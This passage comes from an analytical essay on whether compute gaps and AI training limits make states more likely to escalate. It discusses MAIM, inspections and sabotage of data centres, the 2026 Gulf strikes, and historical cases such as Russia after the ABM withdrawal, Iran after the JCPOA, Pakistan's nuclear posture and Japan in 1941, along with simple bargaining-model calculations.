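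A training limit would improve on MAIM without an agreement because both sides would have accepted a specific cap in advance. But a run slightly above the cap would break the agreement without being a bid for dominance. A leader might also automate much of its AI research without breaking the agreement, using models it had trained below the cap, since a limit on training does not necessarily restrict how states use the finished models. The parties would still have to decide which breaches justified sabotage.

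### Could the wronged state see the danger in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misread its rival. It might see chips stockpiled for a national cloud service, mistake them for part of a forbidden project, and attack. Or it might overlook a new algorithm that needed fewer chips and fail to respond. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said it had surprised them.

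Uncertainty could also push both sides towards striking first. Each might fear an imminent attack from a rival that suspected it of being close to superintelligence. Espionage could make this worse, because a spy who measures a rival's progress may also steal the methods behind it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging states to talk, accept inspections and escalate in small steps. MIRI's David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, saying that most projections put it at months to years.

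Inspections under a training limit would help most with large runs. If inspectors found missing chip-hours early in the hypothetical 116-day run, a state that had already prepared an operation might act before the run ended. But a state that only then started looking for a way into the leader's systems might be too late. Inspectors counting chip-hours could also miss a better algorithm. And if a state used its inspectors to prepare sabotage, other states would have good reason to stop admitting them.

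### Does it matter who did it?

Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could help an attacker imitate another country's methods, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the threat of losing its project can deter a leading state either way.

Covert sabotage works better for stopping a project than for restoring an agreement. If the leader thinks its run failed because of faulty equipment, it will repair the equipment and start again. For the leader to connect the damage with its breach, the wronged state has to reveal, at least privately, that it was responsible, and that exposes it to retaliation.

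Several states might also have a motive for sabotage. If the United States broke a limit that China and Russia had kept, Russia could sabotage the run and leave China to take the blame. China might then face retaliation for an operation it had decided against.

### Hardened and dispersed data centres

A leader can also make its data centres harder to attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined government could place some of them underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be difficult in the near term, because leading data centres are very large and give off too much heat to hide easily. Protecting them would also take time and money the leader needed for the race. They say that if the leader went ahead anyway and refused inspections, other states would have good evidence of its intentions.

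Some researchers think states should build protected AI infrastructure for the sake of stability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI infrastructure resilient enough to withstand disruption and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. Their strategy aims to prevent a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it.

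In the RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a related plan in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse, conceal and harden its own projects, add spare capacity, keep investing in AI and watch China's progress closely. Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. In his view, peace then depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, while under MAIM both sides would constantly be preparing one.

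His case depends heavily on how AI develops. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one country control over the rest. If he is right, a wronged state would have less to fear from one forbidden run and less reason to attack it. If AI research suddenly accelerated, a resilient country in the lead could be very hard to stop.

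This kind of resilience has a drawback for a state short of compute, because it protects a leader that breaks the training limit just as well as one that keeps it. A promise not to attack AI projects would also bind the wronged state after a breach, unless the agreement made an exception. The two countries could harden their data centres against attack and still give inspectors access, but they would then need some other penalty to enforce the limit.

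### What the strikes in the Gulf showed

The 2026 war with Iran gave the first clear evidence that states will attack data centres. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and debris from a drone shot down over Bahrain damaged a third. The damage caused outages in the region.

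In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, Balents (2026) calls these the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later published a list of targets that included dozens of American companies' sites. Analysts told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States had also attacked data centres in the Gulf region.

Iran was able to damage American-owned data centres even though it has far less AI compute than the United States. But it was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth starting one. It also hit commercial cloud sites close to its own territory, whereas a country that wanted to stop a training run in Texas or Tennessee would have to attack the American mainland.

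The strikes have made the location of data centres a military question. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should decide which AI work can safely be done in which countries. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that governments should spread data centres out and protect them as critical infrastructure. Building abroad can disperse a leader's compute, but it can also put some of that compute within range of a state that could never reach the rest. The host country would then be drawn into a dispute over a limit it might not have signed up to.

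### Retaliation against the saboteur

A threat of sabotage is believable only if the state making it would accept the likely response. The United States announced in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney note. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China might prefer living with American superintelligence to risking a nuclear war.

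Delaney sees some room for smaller steps. A state could begin with a limited cyberattack to show that it was serious while leaving time for talks. Mazarr doubts that this would achieve anything, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He counts many more targets than the simulation includes, but both analyses conclude that a conventional attack large enough to matter would be extremely difficult.

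The leader can also retaliate in kind. A lagging state has fewer chips to lose, but it may also have fewer places to move its work after an attack. If each side destroyed half of the other's compute, a leader that started with seven times as much would still have seven times as much.

### Does the leader's AI weaken the cyber option?

Cyber operations are the most plausible form of sabotage because they can be quick, limited and deniable. But the leader's better AI could help it defend against them.

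The lagging state would probably attack with weaker models, as the government tests of Kimi K3 suggest. Russia could use open-weight models, but Epoch AI estimates that these are at least six months behind in cyber capabilities. The leader would also have more chips. With seven times as much compute, it could run seven times as many copies of a similar model to search its own software for flaws.

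However, the leader has to find and repair every serious flaw, while the attacker may need only one that the leader has missed. Repairs also take time after AI has found a flaw. The tests compare models on set tasks, and do not measure the skill of Chinese or Russian intelligence officers or any access to American systems that those officers already have. Security at most American AI companies was remarkably lax in 2025, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, and AI Frontiers judged that Western laboratories were easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones.

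Companies could already build some stronger defences with proven technology, according to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026). The report describes centres designed to protect AI models from the most capable state attackers. They divide their systems into strictly separate parts, let data cross some boundaries in only one direction and use mathematical proofs to check critical components. But they are designed for inference, which means running a finished model, so they would protect the model after training better than the forbidden training run itself.

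That could matter a great deal if the wronged state preferred theft to destruction. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Secure data centres would make such theft harder. Delaney points out that even if it succeeded, the lagging state would have fewer chips to run the stolen model on.

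The wronged state might be able to reduce the run's military value without stopping it. According to Delaney, China could tamper with an American model or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for anything sensitive until it had checked for tampering. Better AI could speed up those checks, but only if the Americans trusted the AI doing the checking.

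Disrupting a stronger rival's training once looks more achievable than preventing it for years. Each operation may reveal the flaw it exploited, which the leader can then fix across all its data centres. The leader may also fix flaws before anyone has exploited them. If a lagging state expects the leader's next model to find the flaw it plans to exploit, it has a reason to act early, perhaps while the evidence of a breach is still weak.

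## How have weaker states answered stronger rivals they could not match?

Several governments have faced stronger rivals whose moves they could not match. Russia was in this position after the United States left a missile-defence treaty in 2002, and so was Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. Pakistan has faced a much larger Indian army for decades, and Japan lost most of its oil supply in 1941. Their responses ranged from years of patience to war.

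These cases show what governments did when a matching response was unavailable or useless, and how long they took to do it. None is a close match for a broken training limit, because in none of them did the stronger side secretly break a binding cap that the weaker side was keeping.

### Russia and American missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend only one area against ballistic missiles. This left both sides open to a retaliatory strike, as mutual assured destruction required. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave formal notice of U.S. withdrawal, which is reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. The treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, so leaving did not breach it.

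On the day the United States announced that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. He proposed that each country cut its arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads (Putin, 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*).

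Russia could not afford an equal missile defence. In a March 2018 speech, which RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* reproduces with annotations, Putin said the Soviet collapse had cost the country 44.6% of its military capability and left it dependent on foreign loans. Russia also had little need for an equal defence, because an attacker needs only a few warheads to get through. If a defence stopped nine tenths of 1,500 warheads, 150 would still arrive.

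According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Soviet planners first tried to match the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes on missile defences and space weapons. Within about two years it had shifted its attention to countermeasures, or ways to defeat a defence, including faster-burning engines, decoys, gliding warheads and weapons against satellites. One study proposed giving a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. Most of these projects were relatively cheap and relied on proven technology.

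The countermeasures also made agreement easier. Podvig finds that once Soviet leaders trusted these measures, they could drop their demand for limits on American defences and go ahead with arms reductions. A lagging state might likewise find it less risky to sign a limit on training if it had a cheap and reliable way to counter a forbidden AI system.

Russia made its first formal response in 2002, one day after the American withdrawal took effect. It declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The declaration was largely symbolic, since START II had never entered into force (Boese, 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). But it let Russia keep old multiple-warhead missiles in service instead of building many expensive new ones. The Arms Control Association suggested that Moscow otherwise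 said little partly because it didn't expect the United States to deploy a national missile defence soon.

The more dramatic response came almost 16 years later, in the 2018 speech, when Putin presented a heavy missile called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, an air-launched missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle called Avangard. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. But the glide vehicle came out of a project that the Soviet Union began in 1987. Soviet engineers flew it twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, according to Podvig. The withdrawal may have helped the project win money and attention, but it can't have been why the project began.

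Russia's older countermeasures had already largely offset American long-range defences. Those defences would not have been effective against Russia's arsenal in 2018 even without the new weapons, according to *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* (Reif, 2018). The US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said the new systems did not change the strategic balance.

Some of Russia's new nuclear weapons have been unreliable and slow to enter service. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reports that the Sarmat missile apparently failed four of five tests and may only now be entering service. A cruise missile among the six had only two partial successes in at least 13 tests before an apparently successful long flight in October 2025. An explosion during a 2019 test killed five people.

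Russia kept its ability to retaliate but did not get the treaty back. Putin said in 2018 that he had announced the hypersonic programme in 2004 partly to draw the United States into talks, and that nobody had listened. He also told NBC that Russia no longer considered missile cuts highly critical now that it had weapons able to breach any missile defence.

### Iran and the nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, enough for power reactors but far below the roughly 90% that weapons usually require. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material. On 8 May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and restoring its sanctions, which could also penalise foreign companies that traded with Iran.

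This case is the closest of the four to a broken training limit, though the United States acted openly and the two sides had made different promises. Lawyers disagree about whether the US withdrawal was a breach. The deal was a political commitment endorsed by the UN Security Council, and it had no withdrawal clause. Iran accused the United States of violating it, while Washington said the deal had never been legally binding.

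Iran could not usefully answer American sanctions with its own, because it had no leverage over the American economy and the United States was already refusing to trade with it.

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year, asked the European parties to make up for its lost trade, and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt food, medicine and aircraft safety from the sanctions. The United States responded by ending the 1955 friendship treaty that the case was based on. European governments set up a special payment channel, but most large companies had already left Iran. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand by the middle of 2019.

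On 8 May 2019, six days after the United States stopped exempting the remaining large buyers of Iranian oil from sanctions, Iran announced that it would reduce its compliance with the nuclear deal in steps about 60 days apart unless the other parties restored its oil and banking trade. In July it exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile and began enriching to 4.5%. In September it dropped the limits on research into faster centrifuges, and in November it resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. In January 2020 it abandoned the cap on the number of centrifuges. Iran let inspectors monitor every step and said it would reverse them all if it got its sanctions relief back.

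In May and June 2019, explosions damaged six tankers near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. On 20 June Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. In July Iran seized a British-flagged tanker after British forces stopped a ship carrying Iranian oil off Gibraltar. Because these incidents overlapped with Iran's nuclear steps, their effects on the American position are hard to separate.

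The combined pressure did not restore the deal. After President Biden took office in 2021, the parties held indirect talks in Vienna, but these failed. Meanwhile Iran took much larger steps, enriching uranium to 20% from January 2021 and to 60% from that April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. In September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. By March 2026 Iran was at war again and was attacking American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

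Iran's gradual approach gave the other side many chances to return to the deal, and seven years passed between the American exit and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. The approach also gave other governments growing reason to fear an Iranian bomb.

A lagging state could exceed a training cap in announced steps with inspectors present, as Iran did with its enrichment limits. But Iran's enrichment worried its rivals, regardless of how many bombs they had, because a fairly small stock of enriched uranium can produce a bomb. A training run at three times the cap would worry a stronger rival in the same way only if a system of that size were dangerous regardless of what systems the rival had.

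### Pakistan and the threat of early nuclear use

Pakistan's case shows how a weaker state deals with a lasting imbalance, not how it responds to a broken agreement or any other single act by the stronger side. India's economy is about ten times as large as Pakistan's, and India spends roughly eight times as much on its armed forces. Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, after India defeated it in 1971.

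Pakistan could not build an army equal to India's, so it threatened to use nuclear weapons to stop an Indian invasion. It could match India in nuclear weapons, and tested its own 17 days after India's tests of 11 May 1998.

In *Posturing for Peace?*, Narang (2010) uses the term "asymmetric escalation" for a posture in which a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. He contrasts it with assured retaliation, in which a state keeps enough protected weapons to answer a nuclear attack, and with a catalytic posture, in which a state uses its nuclear capability mainly to get a powerful friend to intervene. In his account, Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, while India relied on assured retaliation throughout, which lets him compare crises before and after Pakistan's change.

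A threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate with its own. Pakistan has tried to make its threat more believable by preparing for limited nuclear use on the battlefield. In 2011 it tested Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, for use against advancing Indian troops. Such weapons have to be ready to launch before an invader overruns them, which may mean moving them early and loosening central control. Narang concludes that the procedures supporting this approach put the safety and security of Pakistan's weapons at risk.

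The crises since 1998 suggest that Pakistan's nuclear threat has discouraged a large invasion but not smaller attacks. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to remove them but did not cross the line. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India mobilised hundreds of thousands of troops for about ten months and then withdrew them. It did not strike Pakistan after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008.

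India later became more willing to use force. It sent soldiers on a raid across the Line of Control in 2016, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan launched air strikes the next day and shot down an Indian jet. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck nine sites on 7 May, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over four days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft, and India hit several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May.

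In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, places that conflict in a series of wars and crises going back to 1947. Sood says that India and Pakistan usually try to alarm each other with rhetoric rather than by raising their alert levels. Rhetoric is cheaper and less dangerous than moving missiles, but a rival may learn to ignore it.

Pakistan's posture may also have caused some of the crises. Narang concludes that it has made them more frequent and more intense, because Pakistan can press its old claims more boldly if it expects nuclear weapons to limit India's reply. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Moeed Yusuf (Pakistan's national security adviser from 2021 to 2022) and Zeb consider crisis prevention the only smart policy and want other countries to push for serious talks between India and Pakistan.

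An opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn disputes that Pakistan is the weaker side, arguing that it and India are matched in conventional as well as nuclear forces, so neither can coerce the other. If so, India may have held back from invading partly because it expected heavy losses in a conventional war. American diplomacy also helped end several of the crises.

Russia could make a similar nuclear threat against a leader that broke a training limit. A threat over one training run would be much harder to believe than a threat made to stop an invasion, unless the leader thought Russia saw the run as a danger to its survival. An invading army can take a country's territory within days, and every government understands why the invaded country might use extreme means to stop it.

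### Japan and the oil embargo

In 1941 Japan was itself the expanding power. It had been fighting to conquer much of China since 1937, despite promising in a 1922 treaty to respect Chinese territory. In July 1941 it sent troops into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July and soon stopped selling Japan oil, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed similar restrictions. Washington had already ended its commercial treaty with Japan after giving the required notice, so the embargo did not breach that treaty. The United States was closer to enforcing a rule than to breaking one.

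Japan could not answer with an embargo of its own because it depended on imports. That autumn, Time magazine reported that Japan bought 93% of its oil abroad and that many Japanese had come to believe the United States was drawing out negotiations while Japan used up its reserves.

Japan's leaders discussed the problem before the emperor on 6 September. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said that stocks of oil and other war materials were shrinking daily while the United States was rearming very quickly. He expected that Japan would find it difficult to oppose the Americans by the second half of 1942, and warned that "wasting time now can prove disastrous for the Empire." Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American fleet in 1941 but would fall to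 50% by 1943 and 30% by 1944.

Nagano did not claim to know how Japan would win. He admitted that it could neither conquer the United States nor break its will to fight, and that Japan least wanted a long war. He proposed to seize oil and other resources in South-East Asia quickly and build a position from which Japan could endure such a war. The outcome would then depend on Japan's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world. He also said that Japan must avoid war if it could.

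Under the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would continue diplomacy but decide on war if, by early October, it saw no prospect of getting its demands met. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, a chronology by Japan's official archive of Asian historical records, records that military preparations were to continue alongside the talks. The government fell after the deadline passed, and its successor tried diplomacy again.

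On 27 November Japan received an American proposal that required it to leave China and Indochina. The government saw no further chance of a settlement and formally chose war on 1 December, according to JACAR's *Data commentary*. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 134 days after the Americans froze its assets. It captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies within months but surrendered in 1945.

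Japan could have tried to end the embargo peacefully by giving up its conquests, but its leaders considered that unacceptable. Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941* quotes the strategist Jeffrey Record's conclusion that pride and the threat of economic destruction together led Japan to war. Record also draws the lesson that economic sanctions can amount to an act of war.

A state that punishes a training breach by cutting off supplies might provoke an attack instead of making the target give in. A lagging state could reason as Nagano did if the leader cut off its access to chips and rented computing power while the gap between them was growing.

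### What the weaker states chose

None of the four countries relied on copying the move it could not match. The table sorts their answers, though some entries are matters of judgment.

| Weaker state | Did it wait? | Cheaper counter in the same field | Move to another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes, for years before most new weapons | Yes, missiles that penetrate or avoid defences | No |
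| Iran | Yes, for one year | Partly, by dropping its own limits under the same deal | Probably, through incidents at sea |
| Pakistan | No clear starting point | No | Yes, from conventional to nuclear forces |
| Japan | About four months of talks and war preparations | No | Yes, from trade to war |

Weaker states often began with restraint, but it was never their whole response. Iran waited, hoping that Europe would replace some of its lost trade. Russia could stay fairly quiet in 2002 because its missiles still worked. Japan negotiated for months while preparing for war.

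In these cases, weaker states moved to another field slightly more often than they found a cheaper counter in the same one, but the count depends on how widely one defines a field. If conventional and nuclear forces both belong to the military field, Pakistan's threat counts as a cheaper counter, like Russia's missiles. China, with its mineral controls, and Ecuador, with its request for cross-retaliation, also moved away from the original dispute, or at least from the part of it where they were weak.

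Each government used something it already had or could soon produce. Russia had missile designers with decades of experience, Iran had centrifuges, Pakistan had a new nuclear arsenal, and Japan had a powerful navy. If this pattern holds, China would probably turn to its minerals after a training breach, and Russia to sabotage or threats.

A cheaper counter is the least dangerous of these answers, but it may not exist for AI. Missile defence was unusually easy to counter because a few warheads getting through could defeat its purpose. Better algorithms or a copied model would help a lagging state defend itself only if it could do so without matching the leader's system. That might be true of some cyber defences, but it would be less true if the more capable system won most contests.

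The governments also took longer to respond than the time a wronged state might have. Iran first exceeded the limits after about 14 months, too late even for the 12-month window at the start of Gan's pause. Japan went to war after 4.4 months, which would be too late two years into the pause, when the window would be shorter. Russia gave up START II in a day, but only because it had linked the two treaties two years earlier and the American notice had given it six months to prepare.

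### Did a closing window set Japan apart?

Japan could measure how much it lost by waiting, because its oil stocks fell every day and American shipyards were building a fleet it could not match. None of the other three weaker states faced such a clear deadline.

Delay did Russia little harm in 2002, because the United States was years away from any defence that could threaten a large arsenal. Pakistan's position improved after 1998 as it built more warheads and missiles. Sanctions damaged Iran's economy every month, but once Iran began exceeding the limits, its growing stock of uranium gave it more to bargain with, so it could believe that delay partly helped it.

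So a closing window separates Japan from the other weaker states, but so do several other differences. Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons in 1941, whereas Russia and Pakistan both had them when they chose their responses. Japan also had a good chance of early victories, partly because Britain was fighting in Europe. And it could end the embargo only by abandoning a war in which it had already lost many soldiers. Any of these differences might have made war more attractive, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

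A stronger state can also feel pressure to act before its advantage shrinks. In 2025 Israel and the United States had far more military power than Iran, but Israel said it had to act before Iran could build a nuclear weapon. Iran had built up a capability that made its rivals feel they were running out of time; it had not attacked in response to its own worsening position. A lagging state that resumed AI training after a breach could cause the same reaction if the leading state thought its rival might catch up.

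One of these four weaker states went to war, but the cases were chosen, so they can't show how often weaker states do. They are well known partly because the weaker side did something striking. Governments that protested and then did nothing, or that saw their chance to act running out and accepted it, rarely appear in such comparisons.

The comparison is more useful for asking what a lagging state would believe about its own future. If it found a small breach and still trusted its nuclear deterrent, it could take its time, as Russia did in 2002. If it thought the leader was about to gain an unbeatable advantage, its position would be more like Japan's. But Nagano could count barrels of oil and American ships, while a government watching a forbidden training run would have to guess what the finished system could do, and its military and scientists might give it very different answers.

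## Does the compute gap make escalation more likely?

This question involves two comparisons, and their answers can differ. The first is whether, under the same training limit, a wronged state that lacks compute is more likely to escalate after a breach than one that has plenty. The second is whether signing a limit makes a lagging state more or less likely to escalate than having no limit at all.

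A limit could make escalation more or less likely. If the leader breaks it, the lagging state has a clear event to react to and a grievance that other governments can understand. But while the limit holds, it may slow the shift in power that would frighten the lagging state in an open race.

No state has faced this choice, so the evidence comes from bargaining theory, game models, policy exercises and experiments on other kinds of attack.

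### Why would a state fight over a future loss?

War destroys things that both sides value, so it is puzzling that governments fight instead of settling on the likely result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an article on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of a state called Strongland with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Suppose a war would destroy a quarter of what they are fighting over. Strongland could then expect 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6 of the original value, and Weakville 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15. If they divide it 80 to 20 without fighting, both do better.

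In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength or determination and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, because no higher authority can enforce it.

The lack of trust can lead to a preventive attack. Suppose Strongland will have a 95% chance of winning next year. It can offer Weakville 20% today, but next year it will be strong enough to take most of that back. Strongland may sincerely promise not to, but Weakville cannot enforce the promise, and Weakville's best chance to fight is this year.

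Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. In a slow decline, a state loses a little each year, and each loss may be smaller than what it would lose by fighting. A sudden shift can take away more at once than a war would.

A forbidden training run might suddenly shift the balance of power. The leader would then want to promise not to use its new system against the lagging state. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why such a promise is hard to believe. They consider a United States that gains a decisive advantage through AI and promises not to threaten its adversaries' survival. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might look trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its government could also change, or the same officials could become more aggressive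 once dominance was within reach.

Public promises are usually credible partly because breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Other countries normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but they might have little power to do so against a dominant state. A leading state that had just broken a training limit would be even less credible.

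### When would an attack pay?

Some invented numbers show how a lagging state might weigh its options. Everything in dispute between the two states is worth 1. If the lagging state attacks and stops the forbidden run, it keeps 0.4 but loses 0.25 through the attack and the leader's retaliation, which leaves it with 0.15. If it accepts the breach, the leader's new system leaves it with 0.1, so attacking is slightly better for it.

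If accepting the breach would leave the wronged state with 0.2, attacking is not worthwhile. A small change in the state's guess about an unfinished AI system can therefore determine whether it attacks.

If the leader also lost 0.25 by fighting, it would end up with 0.35, so both states would do better with a deal that gave the leader 0.8 and the lagging state 0.2. But once the system was ready, the leader could cut the lagging state's share to 0.1. Unless something prevented this, the lagging state would have to treat the offer as worth only 0.1.

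The evidence of a breach may also be wrong. Suppose the lagging state would have kept 0.4 by ignoring a false alarm. If b is the probability that the breach is real, waiting is worth 0.1b + 0.4(1 − b). Attacking is worth 0.15 in either case. It pays only if

0.1b + 0.4(1 − b) < 0.15,

which requires b to be above about 83%.

An attack can also fail. Suppose a failed attack still loses the lagging state 0.25 and leaves it with only 0.1 of the stake. If b is the chance that there was a breach and s is the chance that the attack works, attacking is better than waiting only if b × s is above 83%. A government that was 90% sure of the breach and 90% sure that its sabotage would work should wait, because b × s would be only 81%.

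The result changes a great deal if the lagging state can act at a lower cost. If a covert cyber operation cost it only 0.05, b × s would have to exceed just 17%, so weak evidence and an unreliable method could be enough. On these numbers, limited sabotage is much more likely than a missile strike. Sabotage could still lead to something worse if the lagging state misjudged the leader's response. If it expected a cost of 0.05 and the leader's retaliation raised the cost to 0.25, it would have started a conflict that it should have avoided.

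### Is a weaker wronged state more likely to escalate?

A wronged state with plenty of compute can also respond by restarting its own training. Suppose this uses up 0.05 and lets the state keep 0.35 of the stake. It ends up with 0.3, twice the 0.15 it would get by attacking. A state short of compute might use up the same 0.05 but keep only 0.12, which leaves it with 0.07. That is less than the 0.1 it would get by accepting the breach, so its real choice is between accepting and attacking, which would still yield 0.15.

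The clearest reason to expect the compute gap to make escalation more likely is that it removes a less dangerous alternative to an attack, though it doesn't make an attack more attractive in itself.

A weaker state may also find it harder to make others believe its threats. Fearon describes how Russian leaders in 1904 thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's recent progress. But it could not correct Russia's mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe mere claims, and revealing how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

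A lagging state with secret access to the leader's data centres would face a similar dilemma. If it proved it had this access, the leader could fix the weakness in its defences. If it kept quiet, the leader might assume it could do nothing and break the limit. A large stock of chips is much easier to demonstrate, since inspectors and satellites can see data centres.

Fearon also notes that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate. A lagging state might similarly respond harshly to a minor breach for fear that accepting one would invite others. The leading state could easily misread this response as irrational and fail to anticipate it.

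In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that weaker states that are falling behind might be drawn to automated nuclear decision-making. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike, as a precedent for automating part of the decision. Such a system might deter a first strike, but it could also start a war over a false warning.

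The stronger state also has incentives to escalate. In a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. They judge war unlikely in all three, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The state with more compute may be the one most likely to start a war. It could have better weapons than its rival and less fear of retaliation, and it would know from experience how useful its advantage was. It might still hold back. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

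Burdette and Demelash's result concerns a state that already has AGI, not one that has just discovered a breach. If the lagging state cheated, the leader could usually restart training. The leader would be more tempted to attack if it had noticed the cheating too late, or if its rival was close enough in compute to leave it little time to respond.

A state without the compute to respond in kind seems more likely to escalate than one with a useful in-kind response, if both would consider the breach equally serious. This does not make weaker states more aggressive in general, because fear of retaliation strongly deters them.

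### Is a lagging state safer to live with under a limit?

A broken limit should be compared with an open race, which is also dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, rivals have a strong reason to stop the leader by force.

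The same assumptions would make a breach of a limit frightening, so whether the limit reduces the overall risk depends partly on how likely the leader is to break it. Suppose the lagging state has a 10% chance of escalating in an open race and a 30% chance after a breach, because the shift in power is more sudden and the state has a grievance. If there is a 20% chance of a breach over the life of the agreement, breaches add a 6% risk of escalation.

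False alarms add to the risk. If a leader that keeps its word still has a 10% chance of appearing to cheat, and the lagging state again escalates 30% of the time, the added risk is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 2.4%. The total is 8.4%, slightly less than in the race. If the chance of a breach rises to 30%, the total rises to 11.1%, and the limit makes escalation more likely. The two risks are equal when the chance of a breach is about 26%. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a limit that the leader is likely to break could be worse than no limit.

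A long pause may make a breach more dangerous because, in Gan's model, a state that cheats later advances faster. A race might produce the same total shift in power over several years, leaving time for repeated negotiations. If a state cheats after a long pause, that shift could happen within a few months, and Powell associates this kind of rapid change with war.

A breach may also change what the wronged state thinks of the leader. Powell discusses Britain in the late 1930s, when it was unsure how much territory Hitler wanted. In March 1939 Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, less than six months after promising at Munich to respect the country's new borders. The British government became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Learning more about Hitler's intentions made war more likely.

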